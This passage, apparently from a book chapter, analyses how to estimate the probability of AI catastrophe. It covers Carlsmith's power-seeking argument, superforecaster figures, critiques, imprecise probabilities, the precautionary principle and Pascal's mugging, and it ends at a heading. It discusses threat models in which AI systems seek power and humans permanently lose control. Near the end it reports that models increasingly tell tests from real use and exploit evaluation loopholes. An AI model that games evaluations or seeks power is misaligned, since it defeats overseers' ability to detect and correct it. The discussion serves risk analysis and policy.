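Carlsmith's report is the best-known attempt to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe by breaking it into parts. It concerns AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. The last step in his argument is an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

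He estimates the probability of each premise given that the earlier ones are true. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to a group of superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The table shows his probabilities, the superforecasters' medians, and the running product after each premise.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
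|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe APS systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Some seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
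| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith bases the 65% on his own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't discuss in his report. He thinks the second premise is likely because planning and an understanding of power would help with many tasks, though companies might be able to use collections of specialised systems instead. He is torn on the third. Developers reward systems for behaving well in training without directly controlling or understanding the resulting aims, so a dangerous system could appear safe. But strong training against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and ordinary testing should expose many faults before release. His fifth figure reflects the large gap between a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and a complete loss of control.

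He rounds the total to 5% and would add a point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%, but gave no new figures for the individual premises. He had warned readers not to put much weight on the number. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

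Raising each of the first five premises by a fifth, so that 40% becomes 48%, takes the total to about 13%. Lowering each by a fifth takes it to about 1.7%. Few people could say with confidence whether their probability for the third premise was 32%, 40% or 48%. If the errors were unrelated, some would cancel, but a pessimistic person may give high answers to all five.

Splitting the argument into premises lets people gather evidence on one premise without settling the rest. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the premises as narrower claims, such as that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test current systems for this knowledge.

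The first premise illustrates how far such evidence can change the total. Growiec and Prettner list forecasts, ranging from 2027 to 2047, of when AI could do every economically valuable task better than people. That is a stricter standard than Carlsmith's, so his 65% by 2070 now looks low. Yet even certainty about the first premise would raise his total only to 7.9% if the other figures stayed the same. Those figures might also change, because people would have less time to prepare for systems that arrived sooner.

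### A nearly shared forecast of damage

Carlsmith and the superforecasters agree more than their totals suggest. The first four premises give a 13.5% chance on Carlsmith's figures, and 10.4% on the superforecasters', that power-seeking AI will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. The superforecasters think such systems are more likely to exist and harder to make safe than Carlsmith does, but less likely to do damage on that scale.

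Given a trillion dollars of damage, however, Carlsmith puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 38%, while the superforecasters' medians imply 2%. Part of the gap is a disagreement about values, because the sixth premise concerns how bad it would be for humans to lose power permanently. Carlsmith gives this as one reason for not deferring to the superforecasters. But if they had given that premise 95%, as he did, their overall estimate would still be only 0.5%. Most of the disagreement is about the fifth premise, whether a very costly failure would grow into a permanent loss of control. No AI system has ever caused a failure of that size, so there is no base rate, and neither side has past cases that the other has overlooked.

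The superforecasters' figures also don't quite fit together, since their overall estimate of 1% was five times the product of their six medians. This can happen even if each person's answers are consistent. Suppose three people answer two premises with 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%, but their individual totals are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. Wording matters too. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070 but only 40% for artificial general intelligence by the same date. The definitions differ, but it's hard to say whether they differ enough to explain the gap. Carlsmith admits that his premises are too loosely worded for a prediction market.

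### What a long chain misses

The safety researcher Nate Soares thinks that the structure of Carlsmith's argument pushed his estimate down. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he observes that people like to sound reasonably uncertain about every step. If they give each of *n* premises about 50%, the total is

1/2ⁿ,

which is 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. Soares's own answers to the six premises come to 69%, and he would go higher still after allowing for other routes to disaster.

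Carlsmith had tried to guard against this by restating the argument in three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This is a weak check, because he deliberately kept his answers consistent and was already used to thinking in six steps. His better reply is that some predictions do require many things to happen, and refusing to split them into steps can hide this. For example, a forecaster should multiply probabilities to estimate the chance that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you.

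A dishonest or careless author can still lower the estimate by adding premises that are almost certainly true. A commenter on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* imagines adding premises such as the universe not having destroyed itself in the meantime. If people are too modest to give any of them more than 99%, ten such premises cut the estimate by about a tenth, or by nearly two-thirds if people stop at 90%.

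Soares also objects that Carlsmith makes catastrophe depend on a series of conditions but never does the same for survival. In his example, which uses numbers that aren't his own, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the technical problem is fairly easy (75%) and the research community is competent (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replies that people might well survive even if some of these conditions weren't met. If they survived in 30% of those cases, the overall chance would rise to about 46%.

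That reply also applies to Carlsmith's own chain. He accepts that catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, for example if someone released a dangerous system by accident or built one out of curiosity. If catastrophe happened in only 5% of the cases where a premise is false, his total would nearly double, from 5.1% to 9.9%. Each chain gives a minimum probability for its final outcome, so someone who accepted the numbers in both could conclude only that the chance of catastrophe lies between 5.1% and 77.5%.

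A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected more simply that a 5% risk means being 95% sure that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed far too confident. But people are rightly more than 95% sure that many specific disasters won't happen by then. Whether 95% is too confident here depends on how strong the case for catastrophe is, which Carlsmith and his critics were already debating.

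A chain can also overstate the risk if a reader accepts an early premise too easily. More power would help almost any system achieve its aims, but the system won't necessarily try to seize it. A chess club could hire better players if it controlled the national budget, yet chess clubs don't attempt coups, because they would lose a lot by trying and would almost certainly fail. Someone who assumes that a system will seek power because power is useful might give the third premise 40% when 4% would be right. Her total would then be 5.1% instead of 0.5%, and the later premises wouldn't correct the error, since each assumes the third is true.

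Carlsmith also has two broader reasons to doubt his estimate. His story is very specific, and he suspects that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong. He also mostly discusses the subject with friends and colleagues who already worry about it. He says he tried to adjust his numbers for both, but only hazily, so readers can't tell by how much.

### Which past cases resemble AI?

A reference class could supply some of the missing support, if people could agree on one. Earlier technologies are the most reassuring candidate. Growiec and Prettner group AI with the steam engine, electricity and computers, which spread through the whole economy without destroying civilisation. But there have been few technologies of that importance. If we generously count 30, the surgeons' rule from the previous section puts the upper limit on the risk at 3/30, or 10%, which doesn't exclude Carlsmith's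 original figure. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 technologies, and we could reach that number only by including far less important inventions. Growiec and Prettner also think the comparison stops holding once AI can do research, including research on better AI.

The risk looks much higher if we estimate it from what happened to species that met a more capable one. Carlsmith, in *Shorter version of report on existential risk*, describes AI developers as learning to build "something akin to a second advanced species". The fate of chimpanzees now depends largely on humans, and many people attribute this to human intelligence. The base rate depends on what we count. Humans have driven many animals to extinction, but rats and cattle are numerous, so the rate for extinction is well below 100%. If we count losing control of their future, it has happened to nearly all large land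 animals.

In his longer report, Carlsmith calls this comparison suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. More importantly, chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people choose how to train an AI system and where to use it. The comparison therefore does little to support the third premise, which is about whether those choices will succeed.

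Industrial accidents resemble potential AI accidents in that companies build complicated systems, misjudge them and sometimes lose control of them. They make it easy to believe that AI will cause serious accidents. They are less useful for judging the fifth premise, because the damage from a plane crash or a meltdown is passive. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but as Carlsmith says, it isn't trying to spread or to avoid being cleaned up. Epidemics are a somewhat closer comparison, since a virus spreads and changes as people fight it, though it doesn't plan.

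A forecaster who can't choose between reference classes might average them. Suppose she estimates the risk at 0.1% based on earlier technologies and 50% based on displaced species, and gives the first estimate 90% of the weight. Her average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5.1%. Nearly all of that comes from the displaced species estimate, so halving its weight would nearly halve her answer, and she can't determine the right weight from past cases.

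Past cases are more useful for estimating single steps toward an AI catastrophe than for estimating the whole outcome. Carlsmith and Soares disagree about whether a serious but survivable AI disaster would persuade governments to act. Soares points to the coronavirus pandemic, which he calls a ten-trillion-dollar warning, and predicts that governments still won't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith finds this fairly compelling, but suggests looking at how people reacted to the much smaller accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. American regulators approved no new reactors for more than thirty years after Three Mile Island, although orders had begun to fall before the accident. These cases point in opposite directions and are too few to give a base rate, but they are at least evidence about how governments respond to disasters.

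Soares also doubts that the warning will come, because an AI system capable of a trillion dollars of damage would probably be capable of killing everyone. Carlsmith was somewhat sympathetic to this and said he was considering revising his fifth premise. If the other premises stayed the same, he would have to raise its probability from 40% to 78% to reach a total of 10%.

### Scenario writers and underwriters

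All these estimates cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, regard this limit as the main obstacle to analysing the risks of advanced AI. A drug regulator may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but she knows what liver damage is and how to test for it. With AI, analysts can't list everything that might go wrong, and they can't assign probabilities to harms they haven't identified.

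Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has imagined. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and costly each would be. Officials then combine the results, and the teams repeat the process so that fewer catastrophes remain unimagined. Keeping the teams apart seems wise, because someone who has spent weeks on a vivid story may come to find it probable.

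The underlying model is a standard one in insurance. If *N*(*t*) is the number of events up to time *t*, and *Z*ᵢ is the loss from event *i*, the total loss is

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_*N*(*t*).

When the size of a loss doesn't depend on how often events happen, the average yearly loss is the number of events per year multiplied by the average loss per event. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI faults cost a country's hospitals $1 million each and happen 20 times a year, for a yearly loss of $20 million. A scenario team describes a faulty update that disables every hospital at once. If underwriters expect this once in 200 years at a cost of $50 billion, it adds $250 million a year. An analyst who used only past losses would have missed more than nine-tenths of the expected loss. But if the underwriters had expected it once in 2,000 years, the scenario would have added only $25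 million a year.

The procedure can also restrain pessimists, because a detailed scenario is never more likely than a vague one that includes it. Someone who gives "some AI disaster" a 20% chance may be unable to name scenarios whose probabilities she believes add up to anything near that. She might then lower her estimate, or decide that most of the risk comes from disasters she hasn't imagined. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't eliminate that kind of ignorance.

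Their precedent is American terrorism insurance. In 2024 the government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. It specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. This shows that insurers can estimate the damage from an event that has never happened, but they didn't have to estimate how likely the attack was, which is harder and matters most for AI. Many insurers had stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, partly because they didn't know how to price it, so Congress set up the programme in 2002. The underwriters in the AI scheme would face the same difficulty, with even fewer past cases. An estimate of financial loss also wouldn't mean much for human extinction.

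### Pathways and barriers

Engineers often study a machine by listing the ways it can fail and scoring each for severity, frequency and ease of detection. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) borrow the listing step. They trace the routes by which AI could lead to disaster and the barriers that would have to fail, but they give no scores and don't estimate a probability of extinction.

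They separate three outcomes that p(doom) figures often mix together: the death of every human, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. For a disaster that begins suddenly, they describe a sequence in which an AI system causes real harm, the harm spreads, people fail to stop it, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and efforts to preserve or rebuild what is left fail. Each step needs its own evidence. Evidence that AI could shut down a financial system, for instance, doesn't show that scattered populations couldn't survive and recover.

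Listing the routes this way reveals some that Carlsmith's chain leaves out. People might hand more and more decisions to AI until they could no longer take them back, without any sudden disaster or a trillion dollars of damage. His fourth premise would then be false, but humanity would still have lost power. Criminals or governments might also cause a catastrophe with a system that does what they ask. Carlsmith deliberately excluded misuse, so his estimate does not cover all AI catastrophes, though people often quote such figures as if they did.

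Sienicki and Sienicki are careful with their mathematics. They define a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them,

*G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*),

and then explain that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the equation is only shorthand. Even a widening gap wouldn't prove danger, because existing safeguards might have plenty to spare. They also warn against multiplying capability, autonomy and access into one universal formula, since a person can do great harm with a system that has very little autonomy.

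The analysis can help someone decide which safeguards to test. An investigator could measure how quickly operators notice a misbehaving system, or whether a power company can restart its grid without the AI it normally relies on. To estimate a probability from the pathways, she would also need to know how often each barrier fails and how often several fail together, but unlike a reactor engineer, she would have to guess most of those rates.

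## The case for reasoning without a single probability

If an analyst has to guess how often a barrier fails, a single number will look as reliable as a measured rate. People who hold the imprecise view think she should give a range, or no number, and then choose using a method that doesn't depend on a precise figure. They agree with the restrictive view that the evidence is thin, and with the continuity view that governments still have to make decisions.

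### Risk, uncertainty and radical uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. An insurer deals in risk, because it covers many similar cases and knows how often each result occurs. A manufacturer deciding whether to launch a new product faces uncertainty, because the situation is too unusual to group with others. The same year, John Maynard Keynes argued that people can't assign numbers to some probabilities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*.

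Knight's distinction seems to count against p(doom) figures, but he also made a concession that helps forecasters. He wrote that in a truly isolated case, it makes no practical difference whether someone can measure the uncertainty. The person deciding turns her opinion into odds, such as three chances in ten, and treats them like any other probability. Knight thought that few cases are isolated, since people face many decisions of similar importance over a lifetime. His exception was a decision on which someone stakes her whole fortune or her life, and a decision about human extinction surely qualifies. But Knight was mostly describing how people behave, and he also thought that most people have little idea how much their opinions are worth.

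In *Radical Uncertainty*, the economists Kay and King (2020) replace Knight's distinction with one between resolvable and radical uncertainty. People can remove resolvable uncertainty by looking something up, or handle it with known frequencies, but they can do neither with radical uncertainty. In one of Kay and King's examples, Covid-19, people knew before 2020 that pandemics were likely, but they didn't know enough to give a probability that a virus would emerge from Wuhan in December 2019. Under Knight's uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but don't know their probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues note that radical uncertainty prevents people from even completing the list.

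The probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to one, and a forecaster can meet this requirement even if her list of outcomes is incomplete. For example, she can give 3% to the AI disasters she has thought of, 2% to any others and 95% to no disaster. According to a review from CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, Kay and King conclude that subjective probabilities are consistent only if people know every outcome, which is too strong, as this example shows. An incomplete list is still a problem because the forecaster has very little basis for the 2%.

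Kay and King advise asking what is going on and being willing to say "I don't know". Defenders of subjective probability reply that people without consistent probabilities can be talked into a series of bets that is certain to lose. In *Radical uncertainty*, published by SUERF, a European forum on money and finance, Kay and King answer that rational people don't bet on most things. People can decline to bet on a horse race like the Ascot Gold Cup, but a government can't avoid deciding about AI, since allowing development and restricting it are both choices.

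One of Kay and King's favourite examples is President Obama's decision to raid a house in Abbottabad. His advisers put the chance that Osama bin Laden was there at anywhere from about 30% to 95%. Kay and King praise Obama for deciding without combining these figures, according to UnHerd's *The madness of Mervyn King's uncertainty* (2020), a critical review. This was sensible if the raid was worth the danger even at 30%. If it was worth it only above 60%, he needed some view about which advisers were closer to the truth.

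### A set of probabilities

Philosophers and statisticians have developed a formal version of the imprecise view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains it by representing one person's beliefs as a committee whose members each have a precise probability for every claim. If the members' probabilities for a catastrophe range from 0.01% to 10%, the person's belief is represented by that range. When the person learns something, every member updates by the usual rules. If all the members prefer one option, so does the person, and if they disagree, the person is undecided.

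The main example in favour of this model comes from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, because they know the chance of red is one in three. But many of the same people would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they know the chance of blue or yellow is two in three. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, since the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse. If the probability of blue is instead a range from zero to two-thirds, both choices make sense as a preference for known odds. Some economists offer a simpler explanation, that people suspect anyone who offers them a bet of having rigged it.

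Being undecided between two options is different from thinking they are equally good. If someone thinks two jobs are equally good, adding $10 to the salary of one will make her prefer it. If she can't compare them, because one is safe and the other might make her career, the extra $10 won't settle her choice.

Risk analysts already use ranges in more ordinary work. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an evaluator might put the chance of a model giving inaccurate information at 25% to 50%, instead of 40%. The evaluator would also state whether the knowledge behind the range is strong, moderate or weak. That label would be useful in forecasts of AI catastrophe too, because two people could both say "1% to 10%" after very different amounts of study.

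### One precaution, several rules

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 1,000 units, and the evidence narrows the probability of that loss without the precaution only to between 0.01% and 10%. If the probability is *p*, the expected saving is 1,000*p*, which ranges from 0.1 to 100 units. The precaution is worth its cost when *p* is above 0.1%. The range includes values on both sides of that threshold, so someone who has only the range needs a further rule to decide whether to take the precaution.

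| Rule | Comparison | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value at the midpoint, 5.005% | A saving of 50.05 for a cost of 1 | Take the precaution |
| Maximin, applied to outcomes | At worst, lose 1 with it or 1,000 without it | Take the precaution |
| Maximin, applied to expected values | At worst, an expected loss of 1 with it or 100 without it | Take the precaution |
| Permit any option that is best under some probability in the range | Skipping it is best below 0.1%, taking it is best above | Either |

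The midpoint rule depends almost entirely on the top of the range. Lowering the bottom from 0.01% to zero only moves the midpoint from 5.005% to 5%. Someone who thinks in multiples could instead take the geometric midpoint, about 0.32%, which gives an expected saving of 3.2 units. Both midpoints favour the precaution if it costs 1 unit, but only the arithmetic midpoint favours it if it costs 10. Choosing either midpoint means using a single probability again.

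Maximin means choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. If she applied it to outcomes, she would pay up to 1,000 units for the precaution even if the loss had a one-in-a-billion chance. If she applied it to expected values, she would pay up to 100. The second version is more reasonable, but it still ignores every probability except the most pessimistic one.

The last rule in the table comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who called it E-admissibility. The philosopher Seamus Bradley compares it with a more permissive rule favoured by the statistician Peter Walley, which excludes an option only if some other option beats it under every probability in the range. The two rules differ when there are more than two options. For example, a half-measure that costs 0.6 units and halves the loss is never the best option, because doing nothing is best when *p* is below 0.1% and the full precaution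 is best when *p* is above it. Levi's rule therefore excludes the half-measure. Walley's rule permits it, because it beats doing nothing when *p* is above 0.12% and beats the full precaution when *p* is below 0.08%. Bradley describes his conclusions about deciding under severe uncertainty as largely negative.

Hill (2018) defends a model that takes account of how confident people are in their beliefs. Someone might be fairly confident that *p* is between 1% and 5%, and very confident only that it is between 0.01% and 10%. They could use the narrow range for minor decisions and the wide one when a lot is at stake. In this example, only the narrow range settles the choice. That is a little awkward for AI policy, where the stakes are high and they would have to use the wide range.

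### Objections to ranges

If 2% is falsely precise, a range of 0.01% to 10% may seem worse, because it has two precise ends. Each end could be given its own range, and so on without limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that people should use as complicated a model as the problem needs. For example, someone can ignore the Moon when calculating the path of a cannonball, but not when predicting the tides. In the precaution example, moving the bottom of the range from 0.01% to 0.03% makes no difference, but moving it from 0.05% to 0.2% matters a great deal because it puts the whole range above the break-even point.

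A range can also be based on arguments instead of a feeling about where to stop. The philosopher Leonard Dung suggests using a list of ways to survive to set an upper limit on the risk, and estimates of routes to disaster to set a lower one, much as Soares's and Carlsmith's chains did. In their reply to him and other critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this in principle but doubt that their own list of survival stories leaves out much. Both limits still depend on the accuracy of the probabilities people use to calculate them.

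The philosopher Adam Elga raised a different problem, that people with imprecise beliefs can miss a sure gain. Someone is offered two bets, one after the other, on a single toss of a coin whose bias she doesn't know. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a profit of 5. But if her probability for heads runs from zero to one, the expected value of each bet runs from −10 to 15, so refusing each one seems permissible, and she may end up with nothing. A government could make the same mistake by rejecting one programme that is useful only if advanced AI comes soon, then another that is useful only if it comes late, even though the two together would have been worthwhile in either case.

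Elga concluded that people should have precise probabilities. Chandler and others pointed out, and Elga later acknowledged, that some decision rules for imprecise beliefs do forbid refusing both bets. However, these rules give odd advice in other cases. Other philosophers think it is acceptable for a rule to permit refusing both. The better lesson for governments is to consider related decisions together. A person offered both bets runs into trouble only if she judges each one alone. If she chooses a plan for both in advance, taking both leaves her better off than refusing both whatever the coin's bias, so every rule in the table rejects a plan to refuse both.

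Very wide ranges are a more serious problem. If someone's range for catastrophe runs from zero to 100%, Levi's rule permits almost any policy, and no ordinary evidence can narrow the range. Committee members who start at zero or 100% never move, and the others still fill the space between. Walley accepted that total ignorance is a useless starting point, but noted that people who assume only slightly more can learn. Suppose researchers find something that is 20 times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. A range of 0.01% to 10% then becomes about 0.2% to 69%. The new range is wider, but all of it is above 0.1%, so every rule in the table now recommends the precaution.

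Ranges are also harder to score than precise probabilities. The Brier and logarithmic scores give forecasters a strict incentive to report their true probability, but mathematicians have proved that no scoring rule that produces a single number can do the same for a range. People who give ranges therefore lose one way of finding out how good their forecasts are, although nobody forecasting AI catastrophe has that advantage.

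### Precaution and its own risks

The precautionary principle might seem to avoid these difficulties. Under the version in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (Vredenburgh, 2025), decision-makers should reject any policy with a high enough chance of very serious harm. They only need to know that the chance is above some threshold.

The standard difficulty is that precautions carry risks too. Suppose a ban on advanced AI would prevent one catastrophe but might delay a system that could have stopped a deadly epidemic. If both dangers are above the threshold, the principle forbids both imposing the ban and not imposing it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they feel losses more strongly than gains they never receive. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* explains that he expects the principle to draw attention to a new technology's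 harms and away from the benefits people give up by avoiding it.

Defenders can limit the principle to harms from which civilisation could not recover. Slower medical progress would lead to more deaths, but it would not usually count as such a harm. This limit removes many of the conflicts, but it doesn't help when both options might lead to such a disaster, for example if a ban in careful countries let careless ones take the lead. Officials then have to compare the two risks, which again requires probabilities.

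Vredenburgh was responding to an article in the journal *Philosophy of AI* by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who examine how humanity might survive if AI becomes a serious threat. One possibility is that people ban dangerous systems. Vredenburgh doubts that the precautionary principle would lead them to do so, because what it recommends depends on how many decisions they consider at once. Suppose the threshold is a 1% chance of catastrophe, and each of 50 new AI systems adds 0.05%. The principle allows each release on its own, but it forbids the whole series, which adds about 2.5%. Looking for a policy that is right whether the releases are judged singly or together doesn't help either, because the two approaches lead to opposite conclusions.

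The problem is worse for harms that build up through many connected systems. Vredenburgh compares them to the decline in banks' cash reserves before a financial crisis. Banks could borrow from each other, and the system kept absorbing shocks until it was too weak. A small accident might therefore give no warning. She recommends something like central banks' stress tests, but says researchers still have to develop them for AI.

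Cappelen and colleagues accept that politicians would struggle to apply the principle and that a European ban would do little if the United States and China continued development. But they argue that an ideal decision-maker would impose a ban at some point. She would take into account that each year of development makes the next year's harder to stop, and would act when the accumulated risk crossed the threshold.

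Keeping a running total is a good answer to the problem of scope, but it needs a probability for each release. The precautionary principle therefore still depends on the estimates people hoped it would let them avoid. If each release adds 0.05%, a regulator with a 1% limit would stop after 20 releases. If she knows only that each release adds between 0.005% and 0.5%, she might have to stop after two or after about 200.

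### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because they would give up something finite for a chance at an infinite reward. Multiplying even a tiny chance by an infinite reward gives an infinite expected reward. One objection is that the same reasoning supports obeying any other god who might promise an infinite reward for the opposite behaviour.

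Very large finite numbers cause similar trouble, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a quadrillion lives. If you give him a one-in-a-trillion chance of telling the truth, the expected benefit is

10¹⁵ × 10⁻¹² = 1,000 lives,

which is worth far more than a wallet. If you make the chance a million times smaller, he can make the promise a million times larger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to the theory that people should maximise expected utility. Maximin does no better, since a mugger who threatens a terrible enough outcome would get the wallet however unlikely his threat.

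Philosophers have proposed several remedies. One is to cap how good or bad an outcome can be. If no outcome is worth more than a million wallets, a one-in-a-trillion chance of any outcome is worth at most a millionth of a wallet. Another is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, such as one in a million. But someone could then divide a 1-in-100,000 danger into 20 routes of 1 in 2 million each and ignore all of them, which is Vredenburgh's problem of scope again. A third is to lower the probability assigned to a promise at least as fast as the size of the promise grows, on the grounds that very few people can ever decide the fate of a quadrillion others.

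Critics sometimes call concern about AI catastrophe a case of Pascal's mugging. This is a fair criticism of someone who puts the risk at one in a trillion and relies on an enormous number of future people to make it important. It doesn't apply to someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5%, so critics have to dispute that estimate instead. A 5% chance is above any sensible cutoff for ignoring a risk, and it matters even without counting future generations, because 5% of the eight billion people alive today is 400 million expected deaths.

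The worry can still arise when she decides what to do, because the chance that a precaution prevents the catastrophe may be far smaller than the chance of the catastrophe. One person's donation might lower a 5% risk by one part in a trillion. But a single contribution to many other worthwhile joint efforts is also very unlikely to change the outcome, and it makes more sense to judge the whole programme than each contribution.

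### What each position recommends

The three positions agree on some policies and disagree on others. The table uses invented costs and effects, with the same loss of 1,000 units and the same range of probabilities as before. It treats each policy separately.

| Policy | Cost | Share of loss removed | Expected saving at 0.01% | Expected saving at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of AI incidents | 0.01 | 20% | 0.02 | 20 |
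| Outside testing before release | 1 | 50% | 0.05 | 50 |
| Ban on the most capable systems | 60 | 100% | 0.1 | 100 |

Someone who holds the continuity view would make a best estimate. At 2%, the expected savings are 4 units from reporting, 10 from testing and 20 from the ban, so she would support reporting and testing but oppose the ban. She would support the ban if her estimate rose above 6%. Someone who holds the restrictive view would not treat any of these probabilities as decisive. She could support incident reporting because it is cheap and useful against ordinary harms, and might support testing for the same reason, but she would want a ban to have a justification that the people it affects could accept.

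On the imprecise view, reporting is clearly worthwhile because it saves more than it costs at every probability in the range. The range doesn't settle whether testing or the ban is worthwhile. Officials who choose either one have to say how cautious they are being and why, instead of presenting the choice as the result of a calculation. This is more honest than picking 2% to get a definite answer, but it gives officials less guidance about expensive policies, which people argue about most.

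A policy that looks worthwhile across the range of probabilities may still be a bad choice if its effects depend on what AI turns out to be like. The effects of open models, which Narayanan and Kapoor favour, depend on this.

Governments must also decide when to act. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. The report makes no policy recommendations. According to the report, progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically by 2030, so the time available for gathering evidence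 is also uncertain.

The expected loss from waiting depends on the same unknown probability. Suppose a year of research would show where the risk lies between 0.01% and 10%, and a tenth of the risk falls within that year. Waiting would then add an expected loss of 0.01 units if the risk is 0.01%, and 10 units if it is 10%. In the low-risk case, waiting may also avoid the 1-unit loss from taking the precaution.

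An "if-then" commitment can reduce the dilemma. A company or government decides in advance what it will do if tests reveal a particular dangerous ability, so it can put off the most expensive measures without restarting the argument when the evidence arrives. However, Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Tests could therefore miss a dangerous ability before release, and the commitment would not take effect.

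## How far a trend can be carried beyond the data

How long governments can wait for better evidence depends partly on whether AI keeps improving at its recent rate. Predicting whether it will requires extrapolation, which means inferring values outside the range of the data. The data alone don't determine how to do this. Suppose a quantity is 1, 2 and 4 in three successive years. If it is doubling, it will be 8 in the fourth year and 512 in the tenth. But the formula (*n*² − *n* + 2)/2 also gives 1, 2 and 4, then 7 in the fourth year and only 46 in the tenth.

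A fourth measurement would decide between these two curves, but it would leave infinitely many others. For any number *c*, the curve

2^(*n*−1) + *c*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)

passes through the same three points, because the added term is zero in each of those years. In the fourth year it gives 8 + 6*c*, which can be any number at all. Someone with twenty measurements can do the same thing with twenty brackets.

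A forecaster can extend a trend along the simplest curve that fits the data, but which curve counts as simplest depends on the terms the forecaster uses. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with an invented colour, "grue". A thing is grue if it is examined before 2030 and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. Yet the first implies that emeralds first examined after 2030 will be green, while the second implies that they will be blue.

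### Norton's material theory

The philosopher John Norton thinks it is a mistake to look for one general rule that separates good inferences of this kind from bad ones. Norton (2022), in *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference*, contrasts puzzles like Goodman's with the great success of induction in science. On his "material theory", facts about the subject justify an inductive inference. Chemists who have melted a few samples of bismuth at 271°C can conclude that all bismuth melts at that temperature, because samples of a chemical element generally have the same physical properties. An inference of the same form from a few samples of wax would not be justified, because many different mixtures are called wax.

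This supplies some of the reasoning Hume left out when Philo moved from frogs to plants. Frogs and people both have hearts, so finding that blood circulates in frogs is evidence that it circulates in people. It is poor evidence that sap circulates in plants, which have no hearts.

One objection to the theory that facts license inductive inferences is that it leads to a regress. Chemists learned by induction that elements are uniform, so that inference needs a further fact to justify it, and so on. One reply is that a fact can license an inference whether or not anyone has justified believing it, but a forecaster can use a fact only if she has reason to think it is true. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022) raises a different objection, that the main disputes about induction are about its proper standards and aims, which facts don't settle. Two forecasters could agree on every fact about AI and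 still disagree about how much error to accept. They can still use the theory to decide what to look for, namely the process that produced the past figures and a reason to think it will keep working.

### The population forecast of 1960

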